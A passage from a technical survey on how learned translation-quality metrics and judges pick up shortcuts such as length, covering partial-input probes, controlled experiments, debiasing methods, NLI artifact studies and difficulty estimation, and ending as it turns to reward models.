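- **The editors saw scores from a learned metric.** The editing software displayed CometKiwi's score for every translation. If the editors had followed these scores, TER would partly reflect CometKiwi's preferences. They do not seem to have done so, because CometKiwi ranked DeepSeek-R1 only fifth on average, while its output needed the fewest changes.

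The first two problems remain even though chrF and TER agree, because chrF compares the translations with the same edited text and also ignores how serious a difference is. Comparing each translation with several independent references would help with the first problem.

Training the probes on DA and MQM scores may also have lowered their correlation with TER. A fairer French test would train one probe on ratings and another on editing effort, then compare each with COMET and TER. If the probe trained on editing effort predicted TER well but COMET poorly, the two metrics would reflect different kinds of difficulty. If it, too, predicted TER poorly, the probes' training would be a less likely explanation for the weak correlation.

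## Finding and removing the shortcut behind a high probe score

A probe's correlation with human scores does not show which features produce it. To find them, a researcher can compare the probe's and the metric's scores with simple properties of the texts, such as length or the number of names. The researcher can then change one property while keeping the translation quality the same, and check whether the metric's score changes. Researchers have tried both steps with length.

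### Comparing scores with length

Length was already a suspect, because source length alone predicted MQM scores almost as well as the source-only probes of Proietti and colleagues did.

Perrella and colleagues plotted XCOMET-Ensemble's scores for the 2023 Chinese–English translations against translation length. The metric almost never scored translations of over 400 characters above 0.9 out of 1, although annotators rated many of them perfect or nearly perfect.

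The annotators' scores also fell with length, because longer translations contain more errors on average. Even a metric that found every error would show a downward trend, so the trend alone doesn't establish a bias against long translations.

Comparing the two trends does not show whether the metric detects errors either. If each sentence has a 10 percent chance of containing an error that lowers the score by 5 points, the average score is –0.5 for one sentence and –2.5 for five. A metric that cannot detect errors but has learned these averages will show exactly the same trend as the annotators. Yet it will deduct 2.5 points from every five-sentence translation, including the 59 percent that contain no error.

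A better comparison uses only translations that annotators rated perfect, because length should not affect their scores. But annotators may overlook more errors in long texts, in which case some of the long "perfect" translations deserve the lower scores the metric gives them.

The same difficulty arises in evaluating summaries and dialogue. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, found signs that metrics for these texts rely on length, word overlap and perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model finds a text. According to *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (2024), their results show that such metrics often correlate more strongly with these features than with human scores. Such a correlation is a good reason to suspect a feature, but separating its effect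 from that of quality requires an experiment.

### Adding correct sentences

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, ran two such experiments on quality estimation metrics. They define length bias as the gap between the average predicted score at length l and the true quality θ:

Bias(l) = average of f(s, c) over texts of length l – θ

If all the texts have the same true quality, any change in the average score as l increases is a change in bias.

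The first experiment used professionally revised translations from English into ten languages, which Zhang and colleagues treated as free of errors. They took the first five segments of each of 472 documents and built five passages: the first segment alone, the first two together, and so on up to all five. Each step adds only correct text, so the score should stay the same.

The test covered two learned metrics and four versions of AutoMQM, in which a language model lists the errors in a translation and their severity. The table shows how many points out of 100 each metric deducted when the passage grew from one segment to five. The ranges cover the ten languages.

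| Metric | Type | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE | Learned | 4.0–8.0 |
| CometKiwi | Learned | 1.5–5.6 |
| AutoMQM, Gemini 2.0 | Fine-tuned language model | 1.7–5.3 |
| AutoMQM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted judge | 1.8–8.6 |
| AutoMQM, Llama 3.1 8B | Prompted judge | 2.5–9.3 |
| AutoMQM, Qwen3 8B | Prompted judge | 5.4–13.5 |

On this scale, a minor MQM error lowers the score by 4 points and a major one by 20. MetricX-24 QE therefore scored the longer passages as if the four extra segments contained one or two minor errors.

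The translations in the experiment may have contained real errors. Freitag and colleagues report that annotators of the 2024 WMT data deducted an average of 0.8 to 1.8 MQM points per segment from professional German translations of news and social media posts, or about 3 to 7 points on the 100-point scale. The experiment's translations had been revised, but if a third of such errors had survived, they could explain the whole drop for MetricX-24 QE, which is only 1 to 2 points per added segment. Zhang and colleagues expect small imperfections to cause some decline but consider the observed drops far too large for that.

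Another of their results supports them. When they inserted a major error into the first segment, MetricX-24 QE's score changed less as they added the other segments. MQM penalties add up, so hidden errors in those segments should have lowered the score by the same amount with or without the inserted error. The result makes more sense if the metric relies on length mainly when it has found no clear error.

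The prompted judges need a different explanation, because nobody fitted them to human scores. They may flag errors that aren't there, and the penalties for these would add up as segments are added. A falling score in this experiment is therefore not enough to show that a metric learned a shortcut from human scores.

Zhang and colleagues joined neighbouring segments of WMT's MQM data into longer texts. They found that as the texts grew, the share of perfect translations shrank, and so did the share of perfect scores from MetricX-24 QE. A model trained on such data would see few long translations without errors and could learn to expect errors in any long text.

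### Rewording the same content

The second experiment kept the source fixed and varied the wording of the translation. A language model wrote five paraphrases of each translation, and Zhang and colleagues kept the two that the reference-based version of MetricX rated best, provided their scores were close. Two bilingual professionals then had to agree that the two paraphrases were equally good. They rejected 92 of the 1,851 pairs, leaving 1,759, each with a shorter and a longer version.

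An unbiased metric should score the shorter version higher about half the time. Counting ties as half, MetricX-24 QE did so in 54.2 percent of pairs, CometKiwi in 55.3 percent and XCOMET-XL in 53.2 percent. The standard error is about 1.2 points, so the learned metrics' preference for shorter translations is small but probably real. The judges based on Llama and Qwen chose the shorter version close to 50 percent of the time in the roughly half of pairs where their output was readable. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it in only 41.5 percent of pairs.

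Results for individual translation directions are much less certain, because each direction has only about 90 pairs and a standard error of over 5 points. However, CometKiwi's 75.7 percent for Japanese to English is hard to attribute to chance. The overall figure for MetricX-24 QE may understate its preference, because a closely related metric selected the pairs and may have removed those on which MetricX-24 QE would have shown the strongest preference.

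The two experiments test for different shortcuts. If a metric lowers its scores because there is more text to translate, a source-only probe can learn the same pattern, and grouping translations by source removes most of the shortcut's effect. A preference for concise wording can affect how the metric ranks translations of the same sentence, so grouping does not remove it, and only a candidate-only probe could detect it. A high source-only score is a reason to run the experiment with added segments, and a high within-source score for a candidate-only probe is a reason to run the one with paraphrases.

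The same approach works for other features. To test for the named-entity shortcut, one could replace "Toto" with "the dog" in both the source and the translation, have bilingual annotators confirm that the quality is unchanged, and compare the metric's scores before and after.

### Challenge sets

Another useful test changes a translation's quality but not its superficial features. If a metric relies on shortcuts, its score will change too little. Challenge sets are collections of such tests, usually with a good and a worse translation of the same source. Because both translations share a source, the metric can't use the source's difficulty to choose between them.

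In *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets*, Moghe, Fazla and colleagues describe ACES, a set of 36,476 examples covering 68 kinds of accuracy error in 146 language pairs. They tested 47 metrics from the 2022 and 2023 WMT competitions and found that most tend to disregard the source text. An older set, DEMETR, covers only 35 kinds of change to English translations from ten languages, but human annotators checked every example. *MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) concentrates on cases that ordinary test sets rarely contain, such as empty translations and text in the wrong language.

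A challenge set can contain its own shortcuts. If a program creates the errors by deleting or replacing words, the altered translation may read awkwardly, and a metric can then score it lower without using the source. Running a candidate-only probe on the challenge set would reveal this. If the probe reliably picks the good translation, the set does not test whether a metric compares the translation with the source.

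### Length normalisation and balanced data

To remove the length shortcut, Zhang and colleagues retrained MetricX to predict error density, which is the human error score divided by the length of the translation:

density = error score / l

A 40-token translation with 2 penalty points has a density of 0.05 points per token. Density varies little with length in the human data, so the model is less likely to learn to associate long texts with errors. After training, each prediction was multiplied by the text's length to recover an ordinary score.

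The retrained metric penalised added text less once passages were longer than three segments, but it still depended on length. If it wrongly predicts a small density for a flawless text, multiplying that density by the length penalises longer texts more.

After the change, calibrated pairwise accuracy was almost the same on single sentences, going from 58.8 to 58.9 percent, but fell from 74.5 to 73.1 percent on passages of up to 2,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method does not reduce agreement with annotators, but judging by their figures, it may do so slightly on long texts.

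Increasing the size of MetricX-24 did not reduce its preference for shorter translations. Across three sizes, the preference was 51.6, 53.8 and 54.7 percent for translations from English. However, this test used the paraphrases, so it gives little evidence about whether a larger model would penalise added sentences less.

A more direct remedy would be to add long, error-free translations to the training data, for example by joining perfect segments from the same document. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, so its effect is unknown.

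Another way to balance the data is to give some examples more weight than others. Behnke and colleagues used what amounts to a candidate-only probe for this purpose. They trained it on the human scores, measured its error on each training example and rescaled the errors to a weight w between 0 and 1. The loss for each example was then

w^β × ( f(s, c) – y )²

where β controls the strength of the weighting. Examples that the probe predicts well get little weight, so the full model has to learn more from the others. The effect was limited, as the first two rows of the table in the next part show. One likely reason is that a probe also makes large errors where the human score itself is wrong, and this method gives those examples more weight.

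### Auxiliary training tasks

Behnke and colleagues also tried three methods that add a second task during training. The model has one output for the human score and another for the second task, and both outputs share one underlying language model.

In the first method, the extra task was to predict scores for Romanian–English, where a model has to read both texts to do well. In the second, an adversarial method, the extra output predicted the score from the candidate alone, and training adjusted the language model to make this prediction harder. In the third, the model had to distinguish correct Wikipedia sentence pairs from pairs that Behnke and colleagues had shuffled. Each shuffled sentence is natural on its own, so the model has to compare the two texts.

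These are the correlations with DA scores, first with both texts and then with the source deleted:

| Method | English–German, both texts | Source deleted | English–Chinese, both texts | Source deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.370 | 0.419 | 0.425 | 0.375 |
| Weighted examples | 0.318 | 0.315 | 0.426 | 0.399 |
| Romanian–English scores | 0.375 | 0.231 | 0.401 | 0.328 |
| Adversarial task | 0.209 | –0.093 | 0.390 | 0.047 |
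| Shuffled pairs | 0.416 | –0.082 | 0.400 | 0.128 |

The adversarial task made the models much less able to score a translation without its source, but it nearly halved the ordinary correlation for English–German. Fluency is part of translation quality, and a method that discourages all use of the translation on its own discards fluency along with the shortcuts. The shuffled pairs reduced source-free scoring by a similar amount with a much smaller loss of ordinary correlation. They also worked better than having a language model replace some of the words in each translation to change its meaning.

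A low correlation when the source is deleted doesn't prove that a shortcut is gone, because the model may just be responding oddly to incomplete input. Behnke and colleagues got better evidence by testing models on Romanian–English data after training them only on another language pair's scores. Adding the shuffled pairs raised the correlation with DA scores from 0.376 to 0.560 for the English–German model and from 0.494 to 0.523 for the English–Chinese one.

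When Huang and colleagues reimplemented the method, the gains were smaller. On English–German, the shuffled pairs raised the correlation from 0.370 to 0.401 on one test set but lowered it from 0.375 to 0.353 on another. Across 14 test sets in seven language pairs, the average correlation fell from 0.615 to 0.606.

Their own method raised this average to 0.652. They corrupted each reference by masking, inserting and deleting words, and had a language model fill the gaps to produce fluent text with altered content. During training, the metric had to recognise the original among 20 such alternatives. The total loss was

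L = squared error on the human scores + λ × error on the recognition task

As λ increased, accuracy first rose and then fell, which again suggests that removing too much single-text information is harmful. On the swapped-source test, the correlation fell from 0.486 to 0.316 for English–German but only from 0.451 to 0.448 for English–Chinese, so higher accuracy doesn't guarantee that a shortcut is gone.

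The effect of the extra task depended heavily on how the alternatives were made. For English–German HTER scores, the correlation on one test set was 0.468 without the extra task and 0.507 with it, but it fell to 0.442 when simple rules produced the corrupted sentences. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to recognisable patterns in the rule-made sentences, a new shortcut that let the model complete the task without comparing meanings.

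Auxiliary tasks can also address a bias in language-model judges. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) uses two to reduce the judges' preference for text that reads like a translation, and reports that the tasks work better together than separately.

### Synthetic mistranslations

Training on examples of the failure is simpler than adding a second task. In *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) created bad translations from old WMT data, assigned each a score and mixed them into the ordinary training data. To make a fluent but unrelated translation, they paired a source with a random reference of similar length in the right language, and gave it the worst MQM score, 25. For example, they paired a German sentence about training twice as many students with "She booked a return flight and went home the next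 day."

This leaves both fluency and length intact, so neither reveals the error. Other examples were empty, cut short or missing their final punctuation. The last stage of training included only one synthetic example of each kind for every 5,000 ordinary ones.

For the test, the metric had to score the original translation, or the reference, above the bad one. These are the results for MetricX-24-Hybrid when it had access to the reference:

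| Type of bad translation | Correct without synthetic data | Correct with synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent but unrelated | 81.0% | 99.1% |
| Incomplete | 68.8% | 96.3% |
| Empty | 51.4% | 94.1% |
| Missing final punctuation | 83.7% | 85.0% |

Without the reference, accuracy on unrelated translations rose from 82.4 to 99.3 percent. But Juraska and colleagues created the test examples the same way as the training examples, so the results do not show that the metric would detect one wrong fact in a fluent translation. They also ran each experiment only once.

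A fix for one shortcut may not affect another. According to *xCOMET* (2023), the metric's training data also included fluent but unrelated translations. Such examples can teach a model to reject unrelated text, but not that a long translation can be perfect, and XCOMET-Ensemble still almost never gave long translations top scores.

### Repeating the test

After changing a metric, researchers should first repeat the controlled experiment on new examples, preferably ones made differently from the training examples. If the shortcut was length, they should check whether the score still falls as correct segments are added. They should also compare the scores with other simple features again, because a metric that no longer uses length may start to rely on something related, such as the number of names.

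An improvement may not show up in results on ordinary test data. The synthetic examples greatly improved MetricX-24's detection of unrelated translations, but its pairwise accuracy rose only from 61.2 to 61.8 percent for English–German and fell from 54.6 to 54.4 percent for Chinese–English. Unrelated translations are too rare in WMT data to affect these figures much. Pooled correlation can even fall after a successful repair, because length helps predict human scores. Within-source correlation is a better check on whether the metric still distinguishes good translations from bad ones.

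A new metric will not change the probe's own correlation with human scores if the probe and the test data stay the same, because that correlation doesn't depend on the metric. Long sentences will still receive lower human scores on average, however well the new metric judges them.

The relation between the probe and the metric can change. If the metric's agreement with annotators improves, the retained share falls. If the metric had relied too heavily on the same features as the probe, its correlation with the probe should also fall, but not to zero, because even a perfect metric would correlate with the probe.

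If the remedy changes the training data, the researcher should also train a new probe on the changed data. After length normalisation, for example, the researcher can train a source-only probe to predict error density. If the new probe does much worse than the one trained on the original scores, length was probably a large part of what the earlier probe had learned. If the new probe still does well, the sources contain other clues to the human scores, and the metric may have learned those too.

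## What a high or low probe score establishes

A high probe score shows that part of the input predicts the human scores in the test data. It does not by itself show that models trained on such data use the same cue, or that everything a source-only probe learns is spurious. Nor does a low score alone show that the data contain no shortcuts. Researchers have often drawn all three conclusions.

Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI), where the same questions arose earlier. An NLI model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The counterpart of a sentinel probe is a model that takes only the hypothesis.

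### What a high score shows about the data

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses of SNLI, a dataset of more than half a million sentence pairs. The classifier chose the right label 67.0 percent of the time, compared with 34.3 percent for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, which covers more genres, the figures were 53.9 and 35.4 percent.

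The clues came from how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was certainly true, one that might be true and one that was false. For the false sentence, many added a negation or described someone as sleeping, because "sleeping" contradicts any activity. For the true one, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Their instructions included an example of this, in which a caption about two dogs running through a field became "There are animals outdoors."

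*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak et al., 2018) ran this test on ten datasets. On six of them, the hypothesis-only model clearly beat the baseline of always choosing the most common label. On one of those six, it reached 86.6 percent accuracy, compared with 80.6 percent for the best published model that read both sentences. On the other four, it did no better than the baseline, so a high score describes the dataset tested rather than inference in general.

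A probe score sometimes describes only part of a dataset. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined benchmarks in which a language model reads the log of a failed AI agent and names the step that caused the failure. On one benchmark, a classifier that processed each step separately identified the correct step in 50.3 percent of 163 failures, the same share as GPT-4.1. But 108 of these failures came from errors that the benchmark's developers had inserted. The classifier was correct on 65.7 percent of those and only 20.0 percent of the natural failures, while GPT-4.1 was correct on 48.1 percent and 54.5 percent. A translation test set that mixes news, speech and fiction could hide a similar split, so it is worth calculating a probe's score separately for each domain.

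The score also doesn't identify the cue. The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) points out that a partial-input model beating chance suggests that the data contain spurious correlations but doesn't show what they are.

### Whether a full-input model uses the same cue

Gururangan and colleagues argued that existing NLI models relied heavily on these clues. They called a test example easy if the hypothesis-only classifier got it right and hard otherwise. DIIN, one of the best models of the time, scored 93.4 percent on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7 percent on the hard ones.

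DIIN's lower accuracy on the hard examples suggests that it used the classifier's cues, but it also did much more than that. The hard examples are by definition the ones the classifier got wrong, so a model that copied the classifier's predictions would have scored zero on them. The hard examples may also be more ambiguous than the easy ones, in which case even a model that ignored the cues would do worse on them.

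Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested directly whether models use the premise. They picked examples that a model could get right from the hypothesis or from simple word patterns, then rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The original premise contradicted it because the girl was walking an ox in a green field. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, which makes the hypothesis true. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would give the same answer for both premises.

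RoBERTa, a pretrained language model fine-tuned on ordinary SNLI data, gave the new correct answer in 76 to 90 percent of cases for five of the six possible label changes. For the sixth, from neutral to entailment, it was correct in only 42 percent. On 300 further examples from a related task, its accuracy was about 75 percent. Simple word-counting models that read the full input scored 16 and 24 percent on the two sets, so the edits had not introduced an obvious new clue.

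RoBERTa averaged 73 percent on the edited SNLI examples and 91 percent on the ordinary test set. The old clues probably misled it in some cases, although the edited pairs may also be harder or have more debatable labels. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that partial-input results are "agnostic warning signs" that a model trained on such data might be ignoring the premise, and that only a test of that model can show whether it does.

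Later work found that the answer varies between datasets. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced one part of the input with the same part of another, randomly chosen example. For NLI, this pairs the hypothesis with an unrelated premise, so a model that had predicted entailment or contradiction should switch to neutral. They measured how often models switched.

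On MultiNLI, the best hypothesis-only model beat the most common label by 26 percentage points, and full-input models switched in only 47 to 82 percent of cases. This looks like reliance on the hypothesis. On the reading comprehension dataset SQuAD 2.0, partial-input models also did far better than the most common answer, yet full-input models switched in about 98 to more than 99 percent of cases. A high partial-input score therefore did not predict whether the full models used the cue. A low one was more informative, since models trained on data with few such clues nearly always switched. (The test is easy to pass in one respect, because a model that only checks whether the two texts share words will notice a random replacement.)

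One of their experiments shows why neither the probe nor ordinary accuracy can settle the question. They fine-tuned the language model T5-large on MultiNLI twice, once with the normal training data and once with additional random pairs labelled neutral. Both versions were 89.3 percent accurate, but the first switched in 71.5 percent of cases and the second in 99.7 percent. A hypothesis-only model's score on the test set is the same whichever version is being judged.

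Xu and Gao found an even larger difference between models given the same cue. In one of their datasets, the developers had inserted an error into each of 311 agent logs, and the agent's written reasoning stopped after the error. Picking the last step with any reasoning, regardless of what the reasoning said, found the error 99.7 percent of the time. GPT-4.1, prompted but not trained for the task, found it 58.8 percent of the time, while judges fine-tuned on the dataset's labels scored 99.7 to 100 percent.

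Xu and Gao then left the error in place and added plausible reasoning to the steps after it, so that the reasoning ran to the end. The prompted judges lost at most 9 percentage points, while the fine-tuned judges lost between 31 and 99. Qwen3-8B, one of the fine-tuned judges, had lost only 4.5 points before fine-tuning, so training on the labels taught it to depend on the cue.

The fine-tuned judges rarely moved their answers to the new last step that contained reasoning. Most of their wrong answers fell on other steps after the error. A researcher who checked only whether the answers followed the cue would have missed the judges' dependence on it, so Xu and Gao also measure the loss of accuracy.

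These results make it plausible that a learned translation metric uses a cue that a prompted judge ignores, but they do not show that any particular metric does. A high correlation between a metric and the probe does not show this either, because it could have several causes. Gain and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how much a metric uses the source separately from its correlation with human scores. They also warn against simply making metrics as sensitive to the source as possible, since a metric's score can change when the source changes without reflecting what the change means.

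### Why a low score does not clear the data

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, constructed datasets that are trivial to solve but on which every partial-input model fails. In the simplest, they copied each SNLI pair three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced each copy's premise with the name of its label. A hypothesis-only model gets the same sentence with three conflicting labels, so it can do no better than chance, while a model given both texts can get the label from the premise.

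A premise-only model would detect that trick, so they also hid the label in both texts. Each premise starts with one of the code words A, C and E, and each hypothesis with B, D or F. The pair of code words determines the label:

| | Hypothesis starts with B | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise starts with A** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **C** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
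| **E** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so one text alone gives no information about the label, as in the earlier example of day and night. A full-input model can still score 100 percent without understanding either sentence.

Real datasets don't contain planted code words, but Feng and colleagues found a milder case in SNLI. Their BERT-based model was right 70.1 percent of the time when it saw only the hypothesis. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6 percent, so the model now solved 15 percent of the examples that had counted as hard. In the training data, children near a camera tend to be smiling, and when the model saw the noun "camera" with the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", it correctly switched from entailment to contradiction.

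In translation, a comparable cue would be the number of words copied unchanged from the source into the candidate. Copied words often mean that a system left something untranslated, so they probably correlate with lower scores. But names should usually stay the same, and a metric that relied on the count would give lower scores to correct translations that contain them. A source-only or candidate-only probe can at best estimate the count, because finding copied words requires both texts. To test for such a cue, one can train a probe only on a crude summary of both texts, such as the number of shared words or the two lengths.

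Shortcuts that affect few texts are also easy to miss. Suppose 1 percent of the sources are poems, and annotators score their translations one standard deviation below the rest. The correlation between being a poem and the human score is then −√(0.01 × 0.99), or about −0.10. A probe that had learned only this cue would look harmless because its scores would correlate only weakly with human scores, but a metric that relied on the same cue would underrate every excellent translation of a poem.

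Feng and colleagues suggest that filtering a dataset with partial-input models may produce data just hard enough that those models fail on it. For example, SWAG is a multiple-choice dataset about how a situation continues. SWAG's developers selected wrong answers that partial-input models and other simple classifiers could not distinguish from the right one. BERT, a stronger model that read the full input, then solved the dataset easily.

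### Spurious correlation or translation difficulty?

Perrella and colleagues write that source-only and reference-only probes "can only learn spurious correlations", because these probes have no information about the translation. A year later, several of the same researchers presented a source-only probe as a useful tool. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* defines the difficulty of a text x for a translation system m and a target language l as the human score of the resulting translation:

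d(x, m, l) = human score of m's translation of x into l

A lower score from annotators means the text was harder to translate. If one text's translation gets 60 points and another's gets 90, the first text was harder for that system in that language. Estimating difficulty means predicting this score without seeing the translation, which is what a source-only probe learns to do.

Proietti and colleagues compare difficulty estimators by computing the Kendall correlation between predicted and actual scores within each system, then averaging over systems and languages. They call this average difficulty estimation correlation (DEC). DiIanni and Deutsch treat a low rank for the probes as a sign that a statistic is suitable for judging metrics, whereas DEC has to reward the probes. Proietti and colleagues still agree with Perrella and colleagues that grouping by system would be wrong for ordinary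 metrics.

They tested the estimators on the WMT 2024 data. The model *sentinel-src-24* is the retrained source-only probe discussed earlier:

| Method | DEC, ESA scores | DEC, MQM scores |
|---|---|---|
| *sentinel-src-24* | 0.182 | 0.246 |
| Translating the text and scoring the results with XCOMET | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Source length | 0.121 | 0.222 |
| Command A (prompted) | 0.104 | 0.120 |
| Height of the grammatical tree | 0.080 | 0.170 |
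| GPT-4o (prompted) | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Word rarity | –0.040 | –0.052 |

Word rarity was almost unrelated to difficulty, and the grammatical measure correlated with it less than length did. The method in the second row had four large models translate every source and a reference-free version of XCOMET score the translations. The probe did at least as well with a small fraction of the computation.

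The two prompted language models, GPT-4o and Command A, did worse than counting words. Part of the reason may be the prompt, which asked what level of language proficiency a translator would need, from beginner to mastery. That question is about difficulty for people, which differs somewhat from difficulty for machines. On the same data, the scores of four translation systems had Kendall correlations of 0.15 to 0.22 with each other, but only 0.11 to 0.14 with a human translator's scores. The two models are also no longer current, so newer ones might do better.

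### Choosing harder test texts

Difficulty estimates have an obvious use now that translation systems do so well on ordinary test sets. In the WMT 2024 data, the best system for each language nearly always scored between 90 and 100 on the ESA scale, which leaves little room to tell good systems apart. Proietti and colleagues used each method to select the hardest quarter of the texts and then looked up the human scores:

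| Texts selected by | Mean ESA score | Perfect by ESA | Mean MQM score | Perfect by MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 84.4 | 21.0% | –2.5 | 58.8% |
| Command A | 83.0 | 16.1% | –3.1 | 51.1% |
| Source length | 82.7 | 14.1% | –4.5 | 43.6% |
| *sentinel-src-24* | 79.1 | 12.1% | –5.1 | 39.6% |
| Translation and XCOMET | 78.3 | 13.3% | –4.4 | 43.8% |
| The human scores themselves | 74.9 | 13.3% | –6.6 | 32.7% |

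The last row shows the largest drop in the mean that any selection by source could achieve. On the ESA data, selecting by the probe's scores achieved 56 percent of that drop and selecting by length achieved 18 percent, so the probe must have learned more than length.

Proietti and colleagues added the 2024 scores to the training data for a newer model, *sentinel-src-25*. Its ratings do not simply follow length either. It rated the football report "City get a nice easy draw at home" among the hardest of the 2024 sentences, but it rated a text of four short sentences opposing a bill as easy. The model's Hugging Face page gives a score of 0.56 for "Please sign the form." and –0.08 for "He spilled the beans, then backpedaled—talk about mixed signals!" *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes WMT's use of this model to help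 choose harder test texts for 2025.

Even as a difficulty estimator, the probe seems to rely too much on length. On the 2024 data, source length had a Pearson correlation of –0.66 with the estimates of *sentinel-src-24*, but only –0.22 with the true average scores. The estimates would normally correlate somewhat more strongly with length than the scores do. If a predictor uses length exactly as much as the scores justify, its correlation with length is the true correlation divided by the predictor's own correlation with the true averages. The predictor's correlation with the true averages is roughly the share of the possible drop that selecting by the predictor achieves (for length, the share is 18 percent, close to 0.22). For the probe, this is about 0.56, which gives an expected correlation with length of about –0.39, weaker than the observed –0.66.

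The training data probably explain this, because the last stage of training used MQM scores, in which penalties add up and long texts lose more points. On the MQM data, selecting by length achieved almost half of the possible drop. The probe may therefore have learned an effect of length that is right for MQM but exaggerated for ESA. More generally, a source-only probe predicts the expected score, which depends on the scoring method and the annotators' habits as well as the difficulty of the text.

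### Rewriting texts to lower the probe's score

If the features the probe uses really make a text hard to translate, adding them to a text should make its translations worse. Two groups at ETH Zurich tested this in 2026 and got opposite results.

Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, trained a language model to rewrite English texts, rewarding it for rewrites that got a lower score from the probe but stayed grammatical and similar to the original in meaning and length. The average probe score fell from –1.56 to –2.01, but the translations did not get worse. The average COMET score for Italian translations by two systems rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.66.

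The rewrites' score on a readability measure that counts long words per sentence rose from 3.5 to 21.6. The words were hardly longer and the texts had grown by only 6 percent, so the model must have gone wrong by joining many short sentences into a few very long ones. When Zogaj and colleagues instead rewarded rewrites for lowering the COMET scores of actual translations, the average COMET score fell to 0.48 and the probe's score also fell, to –1.95.

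In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) used *sentinel-src-25* to replace words in a text one at a time, with additional checks for grammar and fluency. Their stronger method lowered the average xCOMET score from 0.93 to 0.82 across five languages and three translation systems. Ordinary paraphrasing lowered it to 0.88. Human annotators confirmed that the translations were worse.

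But this method was not designed to preserve the meaning. One text changed from "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" to "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today." Annotators found the new texts somewhat less natural. Odd sentences may be hard to translate for reasons unrelated to the probe. Comparing them with equally odd texts that the probe rated as easy would help separate the two effects.

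Most likely, the probe's cues partly cause bad translations and partly just correlate with them. Long sentences tend to get lower scores in ordinary text, but deliberately making a sentence longer doesn't necessarily make its translation worse. The probe can therefore be good at selecting hard texts from an existing collection and still be a poor target for optimisation.

### When difficulty is fair evidence

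A long, complicated source makes translation errors more likely, but once the translation exists, the source's difficulty no longer affects whether it contains errors. Someone predicting a translation's quality without seeing it has good reason to use the source's difficulty. Marmonier and colleagues, for example, want to predict, before a text is translated, how much editing the translation will need.

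A metric that sees the translation can still use difficulty reasonably, because it may overlook errors. Suppose its examination of the texts suggests a quality of e, with a typical error of σₑ. Translations of source s have an average quality of μ(s) and a standard deviation of σₛ. If both are normally distributed, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is

estimate = w × e + (1 – w) × μ(s), where w = σₛ² / ( σₛ² + σₑ² )

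Suppose both standard deviations are 10 points, so w is one half, and two translations each look like an 80. The first has an easy source, whose translations average 90, and the second has a hard source, whose translations average 60. The best estimates are then 85 and 70. The difference helps someone decide which of the two needs an editor, since the translation of the hard source is more likely to contain an error that the metric missed.

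For two translations of the same source, the term with μ(s) is the same and cancels out. The difference between their estimates is w × (e₁ – e₂), so their ranking depends only on the examination of the texts. Source difficulty doesn't affect this ranking, so a metric whose pooled correlation comes mostly from difficulty may be nearly useless for choosing between the two.

The formula also implies that a metric should rely less on difficulty as it gets better at finding errors. As σₑ approaches zero, w approaches 1 and μ(s) drops out. Heavy reliance on difficulty is a sign that the metric either detects errors poorly or gives too little weight to what it finds.

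Using a text's difficulty to score it is unfair when the score is supposed to reflect one translator's work. If an agency gives one translator contracts and another simple emails, and both deliver flawless translations, a metric that uses difficulty will score the first translator lower. Its estimates may be the most accurate available on average across many translators, but the first translator still loses points for errors that other people made.

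The average μ(s) also depends on which systems produced the translations. Proietti and colleagues found that the estimates of *sentinel-src-24* agreed less with the human scores for Gemini 1.5 Pro than with those for most other systems, though this may be due to chance. A metric trained on scores from 2017 to 2022 has learned which sentences were hard for the systems of those years. If newer systems translate some of these sentences well, the metric will still score those translations too low, especially where the systems have improved most.

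## Using the probes on reward models and other judges of text

A reward model scores a language model's responses to prompts. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several responses, to select training data or to train the language model directly. A reward model is much like a quality estimation metric, with the prompt as the source and the response as the candidate, so the same probes apply. But developers usually fit reward models to preferences, where annotators choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and these comparisons change which probe is worth training.

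### Prompt-only probes

Most developers train reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the scores r of two responses into the probability that annotators prefer the first:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) – r(x, y₂) )

Here x is the prompt, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number into a probability. Training maximizes the probability the model assigns to the annotators' choices.

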